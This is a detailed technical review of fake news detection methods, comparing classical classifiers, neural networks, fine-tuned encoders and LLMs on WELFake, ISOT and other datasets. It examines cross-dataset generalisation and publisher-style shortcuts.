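Roumeliotis and colleagues suspected that the prompt was at fault and tried two simpler versions, which did not help. They concluded that zero-shot detection needs knowledge that models lack without fine-tuning, and they guessed that GPT-4o did worse than the mini model because it had overfitted its training data. With the labels reversed, neither explanation is needed, because GPT-4o does better than the mini model and fine-tuning adds 10.9 points to its accuracy instead of 86.3. The fine-tuned scores would not change, because a model trained on reversed labels learns to give reversed answers.

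Another of Haroon's results is ambiguous evidence for the reversal. A model fine-tuned on WELFake scored an F1 of 0.006 on ISOT, as it would if it recognised the articles but had learned the opposite labels. However, its reported accuracy is 0.500, and a model that got almost every label wrong would have an accuracy near zero. A model that gave every article the same label would have a macro-F1 of 0.333. The two reported figures are consistent only if 0.006 is the F1 for one class and the model assigned nearly every article to the other. Haroon attributes the result to features peculiar to each dataset.

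### Word counts and CNNs on WELFake

Roumeliotis and colleagues ask whether language models beat "traditional" methods, but the traditional methods they test are BERT and the undertrained CNN. They do not test a word-count classifier, although Verma's takes under a second to train. Other studies of WELFake provide some of the missing evidence.

In 2021, WELFake's creators tested their own detector, which combined hand-built style features with word vectors and took a vote among classifiers. *Dac-Fake* (2025), a paper on a later detector, lists the methods they used: a support vector machine, nearest neighbours, naive Bayes, a decision tree and two ways of combining many weak classifiers. According to a notice from the WELFake team's laboratory, *Paper accepted in IEEE Transactions on Computational Social Systems Journal*, the detector reached an accuracy of 96.73%, 1.31 points higher than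 BERT and 4.25 points higher than a CNN. That puts BERT at about 95.4% and the CNN at about 92.5%.

Haroon used TF-IDF features of single words and word pairs on the 63,121 articles left after cleaning, with four-fifths of them used for training. The experiment's pretrained model was XLM-RoBERTa, an encoder trained on web text in 100 languages. MCred used all 72,134 articles, including duplicates, and its classical classifiers used GloVe vectors, a kind of pretrained word embedding, instead of word counts.

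The table combines these results with those of Roumeliotis and colleagues. Haroon's scores are macro-F1 and the others are accuracy, but this makes little difference because the classes are nearly equal in size.

| Model | Articles used | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, undertrained | 5,000 | 58.6% |
| Logistic regression, GloVe vectors | 72,134 | 89.5% |
| Naive Bayes, GloVe vectors | 72,134 | 92.4% |
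| CNN | about 72,000 | 92.5% |
| Logistic regression, TF-IDF | 63,121 | 94.0% |
| Support vector machine, TF-IDF | 63,121 | 95.0% |
| BERT | about 72,000 | 95.4% |
| Vote of classical classifiers | about 72,000 | 96.7% |
| BERT | 5,000 | 97.5% |
| XGBoost, GloVe vectors | 72,134 | 97.7% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 63,121 | 98.6% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 5,000 | 98.6% |
| BERT with a CNN | 72,134 | 99.0% |

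A CNN with ordinary training scores about 34 points more than the one in the 2025 comparison. The pretrained models mostly rank highest, but the gap between them and a good classical classifier is a few points, and the ranking varies between studies. BERT scored lower than the classical voting ensemble in one study, while XLM-RoBERTa beat the support vector machine by 3.6 points in another. Logistic regression improved by 4.5 points from one study to the next, probably because TF-IDF keeps individual words separate, whereas a short vector for the whole article merges them. Differences in set-up are therefore about as large as the differences between model families.

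Some of these comparisons are also uneven. The word-count models used the full text of each article, but Haroon's XLM-RoBERTa used only the first 256 tokens, and the average WELFake article has 1,127. It still scored 98.6%, which suggests that much of what separates fake from real articles is in the headline or first paragraph. The counts also imply that ISOT makes up about 62% of WELFake. If so, a high score on WELFake may largely reflect how easy ISOT is, even though WELFake's creators aimed to avoid dependence on one source.

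The classical classifiers were trained on more than ten times as many articles as the 2025 comparison, which used 3,200. Verma's logistic regression scored lower on ISOT when trained on fewer labelled articles, so a word-count classifier trained on those 3,200 articles would probably score somewhat below 94%. Zero-shot GPT-4o, at a corrected 87.7%, would then probably score below the word-count classifier on this dataset, and the fine-tuned version a few points above it.

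### Other single-dataset comparisons

Results on the Kaggle fake news collection that later became part of WELFake show a similar pattern. The MCred paper reports accuracies of 97.52% for a 2020 study by Mersinias and others, 98.36% for FNDNet, 98.90% for FakeBERT and 99.46% for MCred itself. It attributes the first figure to logistic regression in one place and to logistic regression combined with a neural network in another. If the first description is right, FNDNet, which has several convolutional layers, beat a linear classifier by less than one percentage point, or about 17 articles in a test of 2,000.

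ISOT leaves even less room for a more complex model to improve. Verma's best classifier on it was passive-aggressive, a linear model that changes its weights only when it misclassifies an article or places one too close to the boundary. It misclassified 68 of 7,766 test articles, an accuracy of 99.1%. A perfect detector would score less than one percentage point higher, so ISOT is of little use for ranking good models. In Haroon's experiment, logistic regression, the support vector machine and XLM-RoBERTa all scored 1.000 on a sample of ISOT.

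Pretraining helps somewhat more with financial news. *FinFakeBERT*, a study of fake financial news, compared a fine-tuned BERT with five other models, training on 90% of a labelled collection and testing on the other 10%.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 98.6% |
| Support vector machine | 96.0% |
| Deep neural network | 95.6% |
| Passive-aggressive classifier | 94.9% |
| Naive Bayes | 88.7% |
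| Random forest | 87.7% |

BERT's error rate was 1.4%, about a third of the support vector machine's 4.0%. The neural network without pretraining did slightly worse than the support vector machine, as Sikosana's networks did on COVID-19 posts. An 80/20 split gave nearly the same results.

*FakeStack*, which joins BERT to convolutional and LSTM layers, achieved a perfect ROC-AUC, compared with 0.98 for a CNN, 0.97 for both naive Bayes and a support vector machine, and 0.59 for logistic regression. Logistic regression and support vector machines usually perform almost alike on text, so a gap of 0.38 on the same articles points to a faulty set-up for logistic regression. Comparing the neural networks only with logistic regression would greatly exaggerate their advantage.

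The model families differ more clearly on datasets where scores are lower, unless every model does badly. In tests for *SARC* (2025), a detector that also uses information about the people who post and reply, BERT had an accuracy of 0.884 on posts from the Chinese platform Weibo, and a Kim-style CNN had 0.829. Their recall was almost equal, at 0.910 and 0.906, so BERT's advantage came from fewer false alarms, with a precision of 0.885 against 0.809. On RumourEval-19, a collection of online rumours that are true, false or unverified, BERT's macro-F1 was 0.294 and the CNN's was 0.267. Both are below the 0.33 or so that random guessing would score if the three classes were equally common, and neither model was of practical use.

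## Twelve detectors tested on ten datasets

Comparing detectors on a single dataset doesn't show whether they still work on articles from elsewhere. Dell'Oglio and colleagues list twelve earlier comparisons. Only two tested this, one with only classical classifiers and the other with only language models. In their own study, a March 2026 preprint, they run the same tests on all the model families, using ten English datasets.

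### Detectors, datasets and protocols

Three of the twelve detectors are classical classifiers on TF-IDF features: logistic regression, a support vector machine and naive Bayes. Three are neural networks: a CNN and a bidirectional LSTM, both starting from the word2vec vectors that Kim used, and a rebuilt FakeBERT. Two are fine-tuned encoders, BERT and its successor DeBERTa, which keeps a word's content and position in separate vectors. MERMAID trains a separate model on each dataset and uses a small network, called a gate, to weight their predictions. The other three are open LLMs: Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 with 32 billion and Zephyr with 7 billion.

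The team tuned the trained detectors separately on each dataset, except for MERMAID, which kept its original settings. For each LLM, they picked the best of three prompts. They tested the LLMs zero-shot and few-shot, with three fake and three real examples in the few-shot prompt.

Besides the in-domain, cross-dataset and leave-one-dataset-out tests, the team ran a mixed-training test. They drew 100 fake and 100 real items from each dataset, trained each detector on these 2,000 items and tested it on the remaining items. MERMAID must be trained on several datasets, so the team ran it only in the mixed-training and leave-one-dataset-out tests.

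The table describes the datasets and gives the in-domain scores of four detectors. LIAR-PLUS is a version of Wang's LIAR. For LIAR-PLUS and Politifact, the team counted the lower three of PolitiFact's six grades as fake and the upper three as real.

| Dataset | Texts | Fake / real | Logistic regression | CNN | DeBERTa | Qwen3, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity | Gossip articles | 250 / 250 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
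| Cidii | Articles and posts on Islamic issues | 300 / 422 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| FakeVsSatire | Political articles, satire as real | 283 / 203 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| FA-KES | Articles on the war in Syria | 378 / 426 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Horne | Political articles, satire as real | 123 / 203 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Infodemic | COVID-19 posts | 5,031 / 5,526 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
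| ISOT | News articles | 22,855 / 21,416 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| LIAR-PLUS | Political statements | 5,654 / 7,130 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| NDF | Articles and posts on the Notre-Dame fire | 216 / 338 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Politifact | Political articles | 183 / 321 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

Seven of the datasets have fewer than 1,000 items, with test sets of 66 to 161 items. A score on 100 items has a sampling error of plus or minus eight to ten points, so most of the gaps within a single row of the table could be due to chance. The medians across all ten datasets are safer to compare.

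Dell'Oglio and colleagues call these scores F1, but they appear to be accuracy. On FA-KES, for example, the CNN labelled every test article real, which gives a macro-F1 of about 0.35 and an accuracy of 0.53. The published score is 0.53. The natural baseline is therefore a program that always gives the more common label, which would have a median score of 0.57 across the ten datasets.

### Good at home, coin-flipping away

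| Detector | Median score, in-domain | Median score, cross-dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.765 | 0.52 |
| CNN | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| BERT | 0.805 | 0.51 |
| DeBERTa | 0.865 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3-32B, zero-shot | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Always the more common label | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The fine-tuned encoders perform best when tested on the datasets they were trained on. On other datasets, every trained detector performs at about chance level and worse than a program that ignores the text. DeBERTa's score falls by 33 points, leaving it only a point or two ahead of logistic regression. The team finds no significant differences among the trained detectors in the cross-dataset test, but the LLMs differ significantly from all of them.

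Qwen's score is steady at 0.77 partly because of the study design. A zero-shot model learns nothing from any of the datasets, so its performance can't suffer from training on one and testing on another. The two columns differ only in which items the team scored. The in-domain test used the held-out part of each dataset, and the cross-dataset test used the whole dataset. The figure is still a fair estimate of what an operator with no labels would get from this model.

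The median also obscures Qwen's failure on two datasets. On FakeVsSatire it labelled every test article fake, including all the satire. The prompt had defined real news as accurate and verifiable, so calling satire fake was sensible, but it counts as an error in this dataset. On FA-KES it caught only 5% of the fabricated war reports. Even on ISOT, the easiest dataset for nearly every other detector, it recognised all the Reuters articles but missed almost half of the fakes.

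No detector did well on FA-KES, whose fake and real articles both describe military operations and massacres in a neutral reporting tone. Dell'Oglio and colleagues examined some of DeBERTa's errors there and found fabricated reports that named real towns and quoted official-sounding sources. On the COVID-19 posts, DeBERTa classified a genuine World Health Organization announcement as fake with 99.9% confidence, an error they attributed to hashtags and similar social media features. It also classified genuine expressions of shock at the Notre-Dame fire as fake. These explanations are plausible, but they come from a handful of examples per dataset.

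### Why word counts beat the CNN

Logistic regression scored higher than the CNN on eight of the ten datasets. The two exceptions, FA-KES and LIAR-PLUS, are the ones on which neither model beat always choosing the more common label by more than one point.

On the COVID-19 posts, the CNN scored 0.55 and logistic regression scored 0.93. This gap is not a fair measure of CNNs, since Sikosana's CNN reached a macro-F1 of 0.917 on the same collection. Chance in training does not explain the low score, because five runs with different random seeds averaged 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The learning rate is a more likely cause. The parameter search chose 0.00001 for the COVID-19 posts, with seven passes through the data, and 0.001 for ISOT, where the CNN scored 0.96. The lower rate probably left the network undertrained, like the CNN of Roumeliotis and colleagues.

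On Cidii, FakeVsSatire, FA-KES and Politifact, the CNN gave almost every test item the same label. Dell'Oglio and colleagues acknowledge that their parameter search was insufficient for the networks they trained from scratch. Their rebuilt FakeBERT has the same problem. It scored 0.99 on ISOT, in line with the original result on a large Kaggle collection, but 0.68 on the COVID-19 posts. The comparison does support the narrower point that a classical classifier is much easier to train well. Logistic regression needed no more tuning than the CNN and trained in under eight seconds on every dataset except ISOT.

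### Examples in the prompt

Giving an LLM six labelled examples from the dataset under test can raise or lower its score. Llama rose from 0.73 to 0.88 on ISOT, and Qwen rose from 0.86 to 0.92 on the Notre-Dame texts, where DeBERTa scored 0.87. The Notre-Dame test has only 111 items, so Qwen's lead over DeBERTa is five or six texts. But Qwen fell from 0.81 to 0.76 on celebrity gossip, and Zephyr fell from 0.66 to 0.54 on Politifact.

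When the examples came from another dataset, the median score fell from 0.745 to 0.705 for Llama and from 0.77 to 0.76 for Qwen, but rose from 0.615 to 0.65 for Zephyr. Some individual losses were larger. In the leave-one-dataset-out test, Llama's score on ISOT fell from 0.74 to 0.63 with examples from the other nine datasets, because it then recognised only 29% of the fakes.

The results also depend on which examples are drawn. The team repeated the leave-one-dataset-out test with three random sets of examples. Qwen's scores on Cidii had a median of 0.92 but an average of 0.82, so it must have scored around 0.62 with one of the sets. Most of the other results varied by only a point or two between draws, so a single run is usually accurate but can occasionally be very wrong.

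Dell'Oglio and colleagues then chose the examples by similarity. They turned each test item into a vector and retrieved the six most similar items from the 2,000 in the mixed training set. Compared with random examples, this raised the average over the ten datasets by about six points for Zephyr and three for Qwen. It lowered Llama's average by one or two points, because Llama gained 14 points on the Notre-Dame texts but lost 12 on Horne and 12 on Politifact.

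The training pool contained 200 items from the dataset under test, so the nearest neighbours probably often came from that dataset. The gain may therefore be the ordinary benefit of in-domain examples. If the news is unlike anything in the pool, there may be no similar examples to retrieve, and the team warn that loosely related ones could still mislead the model.

Studies of related tasks disagree about whether similar examples work better than random ones. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), a study of deception detection, similar examples generally did better, and GPT-4o benefited most, with an average F1 gain of about 7%. In *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), which sorts subjective from objective sentences, GPT-4o mini had a macro-F1 of 0.76 with random examples and 0.70 with similar ones. The results might differ because a hoax on the same subject as the test item may well be a version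 of the same hoax, whereas a sentence on the same subject gives little indication of whether the test sentence is an opinion. Neither study tests this explanation.

*Collaborative Evolution* (2025), on fake news about new events, offers some support. Its examples, which were texts close to the test item with guessed labels, worked better than correctly labelled examples from the training set. Diversity is a weaker criterion for choosing examples. In *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?*, Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues (2025) made their examples as varied as possible, which sometimes made the scores steadier but did not reliably raise them. Fine-tuned models often beat every kind of prompt in their tests, as DeBERTa did in-domain.

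Whether examples help may also depend on the model's size. In *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026), a benchmark of financial misinformation, adding examples lowered the accuracy of smaller models and raised that of larger ones. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy rose from 45.2% with no examples to 57.5% with eight. Even with examples, no model in that test scored above 58.4%.

### MERMAID with little data and with a lot

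The next table gives median scores for the two tests in which detectors learned from several datasets at once.

| Detector | 2,000 mixed items | Leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| CNN | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| BERT | 0.77 | 0.545 |
| DeBERTa | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| MERMAID | 0.67 | 0.645 |
| Qwen3-32B, zero-shot | 0.75 | 0.77 |

This report corrects the preprint's leave-one-dataset-out figures for logistic regression and the CNN. In the preprint's results table, logistic regression and BERT have identical rows, as do the support vector machine and the LSTM, and the CNN's row differs from the LSTM's in one cell. Accuracies recomputed from the per-class recall in the supplement show that the repeated rows belong to BERT and the support vector machine. The correction lowers the median for logistic regression from 0.545 to 0.53 and leaves the CNN's at 0.52.

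With 2,000 mixed training items, MERMAID scored well below DeBERTa, for example 0.62 against 0.83 on celebrity gossip. Dell'Oglio and colleagues attribute this to a collapse of the gate, which they measure with entropy and the coefficient of variation. Entropy is close to 0 when the gate puts all its weight on one specialist for a given text. The coefficient of variation, calculated from the total weight each specialist receives over a batch, is 0 if all ten receive the same and 3 if one receives everything. On FakeVsSatire the entropy was 0.002 and the coefficient 2.998.

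Those values do not prove that the gate failed, because FakeVsSatire is a single dataset with its own specialist, and a perfect gate would send every item to that specialist. The team's mixed test set, which has 40 items from each dataset, is better evidence. If each batch contained a mixture, correct routing would spread the weight evenly and give a coefficient near 0. The coefficient was 2.42, which is consistent with one specialist receiving about four-fifths of the weight.

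MERMAID's worst score, 0.25 on Cidii, is probably due to a labelling error. Its published precision and recall fit a test set that is about 63% fake, whereas the other detectors' figures fit the true share of about 38%. If the labels were reversed in this run, the correct score is 0.75, and MERMAID's median rises from 0.67 to 0.71. It would still trail DeBERTa and BERT, but would be no worse than logistic regression.

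More training data helped MERMAID on some datasets. When the team trained it on 100, 150 and 200 items per class from each of six datasets, its score on celebrity gossip rose from 0.47 to 0.57 to 0.68, while DeBERTa stayed around 0.8. However, MERMAID's score on the mixed test set fell from 0.64 to 0.54. In another version of the experiment, the team trained on 40% of every dataset, roughly 28,600 items, and MERMAID reached 0.84 on a mixed test set, compared with 0.92 for DeBERTa and 0.87 for the plain CNN.

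MERMAID compares best with the other trained detectors when the test dataset is new. In the leave-one-dataset-out test, it was the best trained detector, or tied for best, on six of the ten datasets, scoring 0.83 on Horne and 0.81 on Politifact. It labelled almost every COVID-19 post fake and scored 0.48 on that dataset. Zero-shot Qwen, without any training on the task, had a median score 12.5 points higher than MERMAID's.

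Liguori, Pisani and colleagues (2025), who invented MERMAID, reported more modest results in *Breaking domain barriers*. They held out each of five datasets in turn and trained on the other four. MERMAID's macro-F1 was 0.52 on GossipCop and LIAR, 0.58 on PolitiFact and on the COVID-19 collection CoAID, and 0.65 on a set of news about the 2016 US election. It beat four rival methods on all five datasets, by 0.5 to 16 points. On CoAID, MERMAID's gate always chose the same specialist, so the routing problem was known before the ten-dataset test.

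On Politifact, MERMAID's per-class figures in the ten-dataset test give a macro-F1 of 0.76, compared with 0.58 in its inventors' experiment. It trained on nine datasets instead of four, and three of the nine (ISOT, Horne and FakeVsSatire) contain news from around the 2016 US election, so the training data already covered Politifact's subject and period.

Dell'Oglio and colleagues also suggest that encoders do better on a held-out dataset when the training pool is larger, but their design can hardly test this because seven of the ten pools differ in size by less than 1%. DeBERTa's best score, 0.83, came with by far the smallest pool, which left out ISOT.

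### Subject, genre and labels

To find out what makes a new dataset difficult, the team split the cross-dataset scores by breadth of subject and by genre. They classed Cidii, FA-KES, Infodemic and NDF as narrow, because each covers one event or issue, and the other six as broad. For genre, they put the six datasets that contain only articles in one group and the four with posts, short claims or a mixture of lengths in the other. They concluded that detectors transfer best between datasets of the same kind.

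The published averages support this only in part. DeBERTa averages 0.58 when the training and test datasets are both broad, and between 0.51 and 0.53 in the other three combinations. Training and testing on narrow datasets does no better than mixing narrow and broad ones, which is unsurprising because two narrow datasets can cover unrelated subjects, such as the war in Syria and the fire at Notre-Dame. The results by genre are similar, with an average of 0.57 when both datasets consist of articles and between 0.52 and 0.55 otherwise.

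The team also state that detectors trained on articles do better on short texts than detectors trained on short texts do on articles. For DeBERTa the difference is about two points, and its direction depends on whether the table's columns are training sets, as in the caption, or test sets, as in parts of the discussion.

The two splits also group the datasets almost identically, differing only on FA-KES, which has articles on a narrow subject, and LIAR-PLUS, which has short claims on broad subjects. An effect of subject would therefore look nearly the same as an effect of length in these averages. Dell'Oglio and colleagues warn that their design cannot separate such causes, so it does not support their later remark that genre mismatch contributes independently.

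They suspect, more cautiously, that LIAR-PLUS was the hardest dataset to classify when held out of training because its six grades do not fit a choice between fake and real. But Politifact uses the same grades and cut-off, and DeBERTa scored 0.67 on it and MERMAID 0.81. The texts seem at least as likely a cause as the labels. LIAR-PLUS consists of single statements, and a BERT trained on the other nine datasets labelled 98% of the false statements and 96% of the true ones as fake.

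The team tested the effect of labelling satire as real by removing FakeVsSatire and Horne, which use that rule, from the training pool and repeating the leave-one-dataset-out test. The average change was close to zero. Logistic regression lost about one point on ISOT, not the 21 points the team highlights, which come from comparing it with a misplaced BERT score.

Some of the other swings are real and large. After the team removed about 1% of the training items, DeBERTa gained 13 points on Cidii and MERMAID lost 15 on celebrity gossip. If such a small change can move a score that far, MERMAID's 4.5-point lead over DeBERTa in the median is weak evidence that it generalises better.

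### How far the LLM scores carry

The texts in all ten datasets date from 2021 or earlier, so the LLMs' pretraining data may include some of the stories or later corrections of them. Dell'Oglio and colleagues think any such effect is small because examples from other datasets lowered the LLMs' scores, but misleading examples could confuse a model whether or not its pretraining data included the test articles. A cleaner test, which they leave to future work, would use only news published after a model's training data ends. Until someone runs that test on these detectors, the 23-point gap between zero-shot Qwen and DeBERTa on unfamiliar datasets is best treated as an upper estimate of the gap between these two models on fresh news.

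The choice of models, by contrast, works against the LLMs. The three tested have between 7 and 32 billion parameters and are far weaker than the frontier models of late 2026, and the team switched off Qwen's ability to reason before answering. Stronger models would probably miss fewer of the ISOT fakes, but they would not necessarily score higher on FakeVsSatire unless the prompt explained the dataset's rule. All the datasets are in English, so the medians don't show how any of the twelve detectors would do in another language.

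## Publisher style, duplicates and other shortcuts

The trained detectors in the ten-dataset test did no better than chance on unfamiliar datasets. Shortcut learning explains much of this failure. A model can score well on one dataset by relying on a surface feature that correlates with the label there but is unrelated to truth. The most common shortcut in fake news detection is the publisher. When all the real articles come from one group of outlets and all the fakes from another, a model can sort them by house style alone.

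### Why training favours the publisher

Verma treats each article as a pair d = (s, c), where s is the publisher's signature (its style, formatting and editorial habits) and c is the content that bears on whether the story is true. In ISOT, s predicts the label almost perfectly because all the real articles come from Reuters. Rules based on s or c would therefore make equally few training errors, and the model learns whichever is easier. The signature is easier to learn because house style shows in nearly every sentence, whereas the evidence for a claim usually lies outside the article. Adding more articles from the same outlets doesn't help, because they follow the same pattern.

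Publisher-level labels make the problem worse. Suppose a dataset contains 500 articles from a reputable outlet, 20 of them false, and 500 from a disreputable one, 150 of them accurate. If every article takes its outlet's label, a program that only recognises the outlet scores 100%, while one that judges the truth of every article perfectly scores 83%, because the labels are wrong for 170 articles. If each article is labelled individually, the perfect judge scores 100%, but the program that only recognises the outlet still scores 83%. To gain the other 17 points, it would have to find signs of truth in the text.

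A dataset needs true and false articles from the same publisher to show whether a classifier detects falsehood or only recognises the publisher. Verma suggests using articles that an outlet later retracted or corrected, or pairing articles by outlet and subject. Reputable outlets retract few stories, so a dataset of retractions would probably be small.

### The ISOT audit

In September 2026, Verma audited the ISOT dataset by removing suspected leaks while keeping the classifier fixed (a logistic regression on TF-IDF features). A leak is information that reveals the label in the dataset but would be unavailable or unhelpful in real use.

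The subject field alone is enough to tell the real articles from the fake ones. Every real article has the subject "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and the fake articles have six other subjects, such as "left-news" and "Government News". A classifier given only this field had an F1 of 1.000.

The name of the news agency is nearly as revealing. Real articles typically open with a city and "(Reuters)". This tag occurs in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fakes, so a program that labelled an article real whenever it found the tag would classify about 99.6% of articles correctly.

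Duplicates let a classifier score well by memorising articles that appear in both the training and test sets. When Verma split ISOT at random without removing repeated texts, 1,739 of the 8,978 test articles (19.4%) also appeared word for word in the training set.

| Input to the logistic regression | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject field only | 1.0000 |
| Title and body, nothing removed | 0.9935 |
| Title and body, Reuters name removed | 0.9886 |
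| Title and body, duplicates removed | 0.9865 |
| Title and body, both removed | 0.9814 |

Removing all these leaks lowers the score by only 1.21 points compared with training on the raw text. Verma's claim that roughly a fifth of the score on the raw text reflects memorised articles seems too strong, because removing the duplicates lowered F1 by 0.7 points. The classifier would evidently have labelled most of those articles correctly without memorising them.

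Cleaning has so little effect because the remaining signal is spread across the whole vocabulary. Verma tried nine versions of the word features, with vocabularies of 5,000 to 175,406 terms, and F1 stayed between 0.977 and 0.984. With titles alone, F1 was 0.927. Verma also deleted the words with the largest weights, such as "said" and "video". F1 was 0.960 without the top 100 words and 0.926 without the top 1,000. Filtering out a list of giveaway words is therefore not enough to clean ISOT.

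These tests show that the signal is widespread, but they can't show whether it is related to truth. Verma investigated this by changing the test articles.

### Unseen subjects

Verma trained on Reuters political news and on fakes filed under "News", "politics" and "left-news", then tested on Reuters world news and fakes filed under "Government News", "US_News" and "Middle-east". This split also lowered the share of fakes in the test set from 46.1% to 11.9%. To separate the effect of the change in subject from the effect of the lower share of fakes, Verma repeatedly drew random samples of the real test articles, just large enough to bring the share of fakes back to 46.1%.

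The table compares the best linear classifier, the passive-aggressive one, with a fine-tuned DistilBERT.

| Test | Linear classifier | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| F1, random split | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| F1, unseen subjects | 0.807 | 0.259 |
| F1, unseen subjects, 46.1% fakes | 0.943 | 0.689 |
| ROC-AUC, unseen subjects | 0.987 | 0.965 |

The linear classifier's F1 fell by 18.4 points, 13.6 from the changed share of fakes and 4.8 from worse detection. Its recall fell from 98.8% to 95.0%, and the share of real articles it wrongly flagged as fake rose from 0.6% to about 5.5%. Because fakes made up only 12% of the stream, those false alarms cut precision from 99% to 70%.

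Verma puts the genuine loss at 5.2 points of average precision, a score that summarises precision over all thresholds. Average precision also depends on how common fakes are, so the F1 at an equal share of fakes is better evidence. Both figures suggest that the linear classifier kept most of its ability on new subjects.

DistilBERT flagged about 77% of the genuine world-news articles as fake. Its F1 averaged 0.258 over five random seeds, so the poor result was not limited to one training run. A better threshold would have raised F1 to about 0.80, but finding it would require labelled articles on the new subjects. Validation did not reveal the problem because the validation articles came from the training subjects, and DistilBERT scored 0.9995 on them.

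Verma concludes that DistilBERT, the larger model, learned the publisher's style more closely, but its errors are at least as strong evidence that it learned subject matter. The real articles come from Reuters in both the training and the test set, so a detector that had learned only Reuters' style should have recognised its world news too. Verma also kept punctuation and digits for DistilBERT but removed them for the linear classifier, and argues that this difference can only favour DistilBERT. However, punctuation is part of house style, so it may have supplied cues that failed on new subjects. The experiment covers one small encoder with standard settings, and a tuned or larger model might behave differently.

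When trained on older articles and tested on the newest, the linear classifier had an F1 of 0.991 at an equal share of fakes, the same as with a random split. Publishers' habits changed little over the period the articles cover, so the classifier can still use the shortcut on later articles from the same outlets.

Verma calls the last test decisive. All the models were trained on the whole of ISOT and then classified 1,267 statements from LIAR. Their ROC-AUCs were close to chance, at 0.540 for logistic regression, 0.562 for the passive-aggressive classifier and 0.569 for DistilBERT. All were less accurate than labelling every statement real, which gives 56.4% accuracy.

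The result is weaker evidence than it looks because LIAR's statements are far shorter than ISOT's articles, so the test changed genre and length as well as publisher. In the ten-dataset test, logistic regression performed poorly on LIAR even when trained on LIAR's own statements. A fairer test of ISOT uses other collections of full articles.

### From ISOT to other article collections

Kishi and colleagues ran such a test in March 2026. They trained BERT separately on ISOT, FakeNewsNet and Kaggle's fake news collection, and scored each model on all three. They also trained BERT on 407,970 NELA-GT-2019 articles, labelled by publisher. The table shows macro-F1, with scores on a model's own dataset in italics.

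| Training data | Kaggle | FakeNewsNet | ISOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | *0.631* | 0.437 | 0.816 |
| FakeNewsNet | 0.462 | *0.768* | 0.482 |
| ISOT | 0.354 | 0.224 | *0.999* |
| NELA-GT-2019 | 0.671 | 0.600 | 0.961 |
| ISOT and NELA-GT-2019 | 0.704 | 0.589 | *0.993* |
| None (Llama 3.1, zero-shot) | 0.667 | 0.604 | 0.851 |

The model trained on ISOT gave almost every article from elsewhere the same label. On Kaggle its accuracy was 54.8%, and a classifier that reaches that accuracy by giving every article the same label has a macro-F1 of 0.354. On FakeNewsNet, where most articles are real, its accuracy was 28.5%, so the label must have been "fake". A detector that had learned to recognise Reuters articles and label everything else fake would be expected to behave this way.

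The Kaggle column deserves less weight than the others. BERT scored only 0.631 after training on Kaggle's own articles, although other studies report accuracies of 97% to 99% on that collection. Kishi and colleagues think the score was lower because the official test split prevented leakage. Errors in the test labels could also explain it, since Kaggle competitions normally keep those labels private and no model scored above about 0.70. The model trained on NELA-GT also scored higher than the one trained on Kaggle's own articles.

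Adding the NELA-GT articles to each small dataset raised cross-dataset F1 by 27.0 points on average and lowered the in-domain score by 0.7. The gain came from NELA-GT itself, since a model trained on it alone averaged 0.744 on the same tests, compared with 0.733 for models trained on NELA-GT plus a small dataset. A large collection with rough labels was therefore more useful for unfamiliar articles than a small one with supposedly better labels, and combining the two gave no further improvement.

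Some of this gain may reflect publishers' reputations more than the truth of individual articles. The largest improvement, 46 points, was on ISOT for the model trained on FakeNewsNet, and ISOT's labels, like NELA-GT's, follow the publisher. On FakeNewsNet, whose celebrity stories mostly have individual ratings, the NELA-GT model reached only 0.600, about the same as Llama 3.1 with no training.

Kishi and colleagues also used the NELA-GT articles without their labels, training the model to give the same answer when its input changes slightly. This also reinforces the model's shortcuts. The method raised in-domain scores by 0.7 points on average, but it lowered the Kaggle-trained model's score on ISOT from 0.816 to 0.616.

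### Unseen outlets

A direct way to measure how much a classifier depends on publishers is to test it on publishers that were not in its training data. In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) did this with NELA-GT-2018, comparing a random split of the articles with one that kept all of each outlet's articles in a single set (training, validation or test). Half the articles were reliable and half unreliable, so guessing would score 50%.

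| Model and input | Random split | Unseen outlets | Shuffled outlet labels, random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, title | 77.5% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| RoBERTa, title | 85.2% | 70.4% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa, title and article | 96.9% | 80.4% | 95.0% |

For the last column, the team randomly reassigned the reliability labels among the outlets, so a model could score well only by recognising the outlet. RoBERTa still reached 95.0%. This shows that RoBERTa can memorise outlets, but not that it relies only on memorisation when the labels are genuine. Its 80.4% on unseen outlets suggests that unreliable outlets also share some habits.

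RoBERTa's accuracy on unseen outlets ranged from below 60% to above 90% over five random splits. Zhou and colleagues found that it did best on outlets that resembled a training outlet with the same label. A new site that imitates an established newspaper might therefore escape detection. RoBERTa also tended to make errors on political stories, while it handled sports well.

Bozarth and Budak (2020) had already reported a similar fall for word counts in *Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification*. A network trained on the TF-IDF values of words and word pairs had a ROC-AUC of 0.97 on a random split of NELA-GT and 0.72 on unseen outlets, even though they had deleted thousands of outlet names and related phrases from the articles. They suggest that subtler habits of style remained, such as the New York Times's use of "Mr." for the president.

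The score of a detector that used only style and psychological features fell much less, from 0.80 to 0.73. The two falls aren't strictly comparable, because this result comes from a different collection, articles about the 2016 US election, and the detector started from a lower score.

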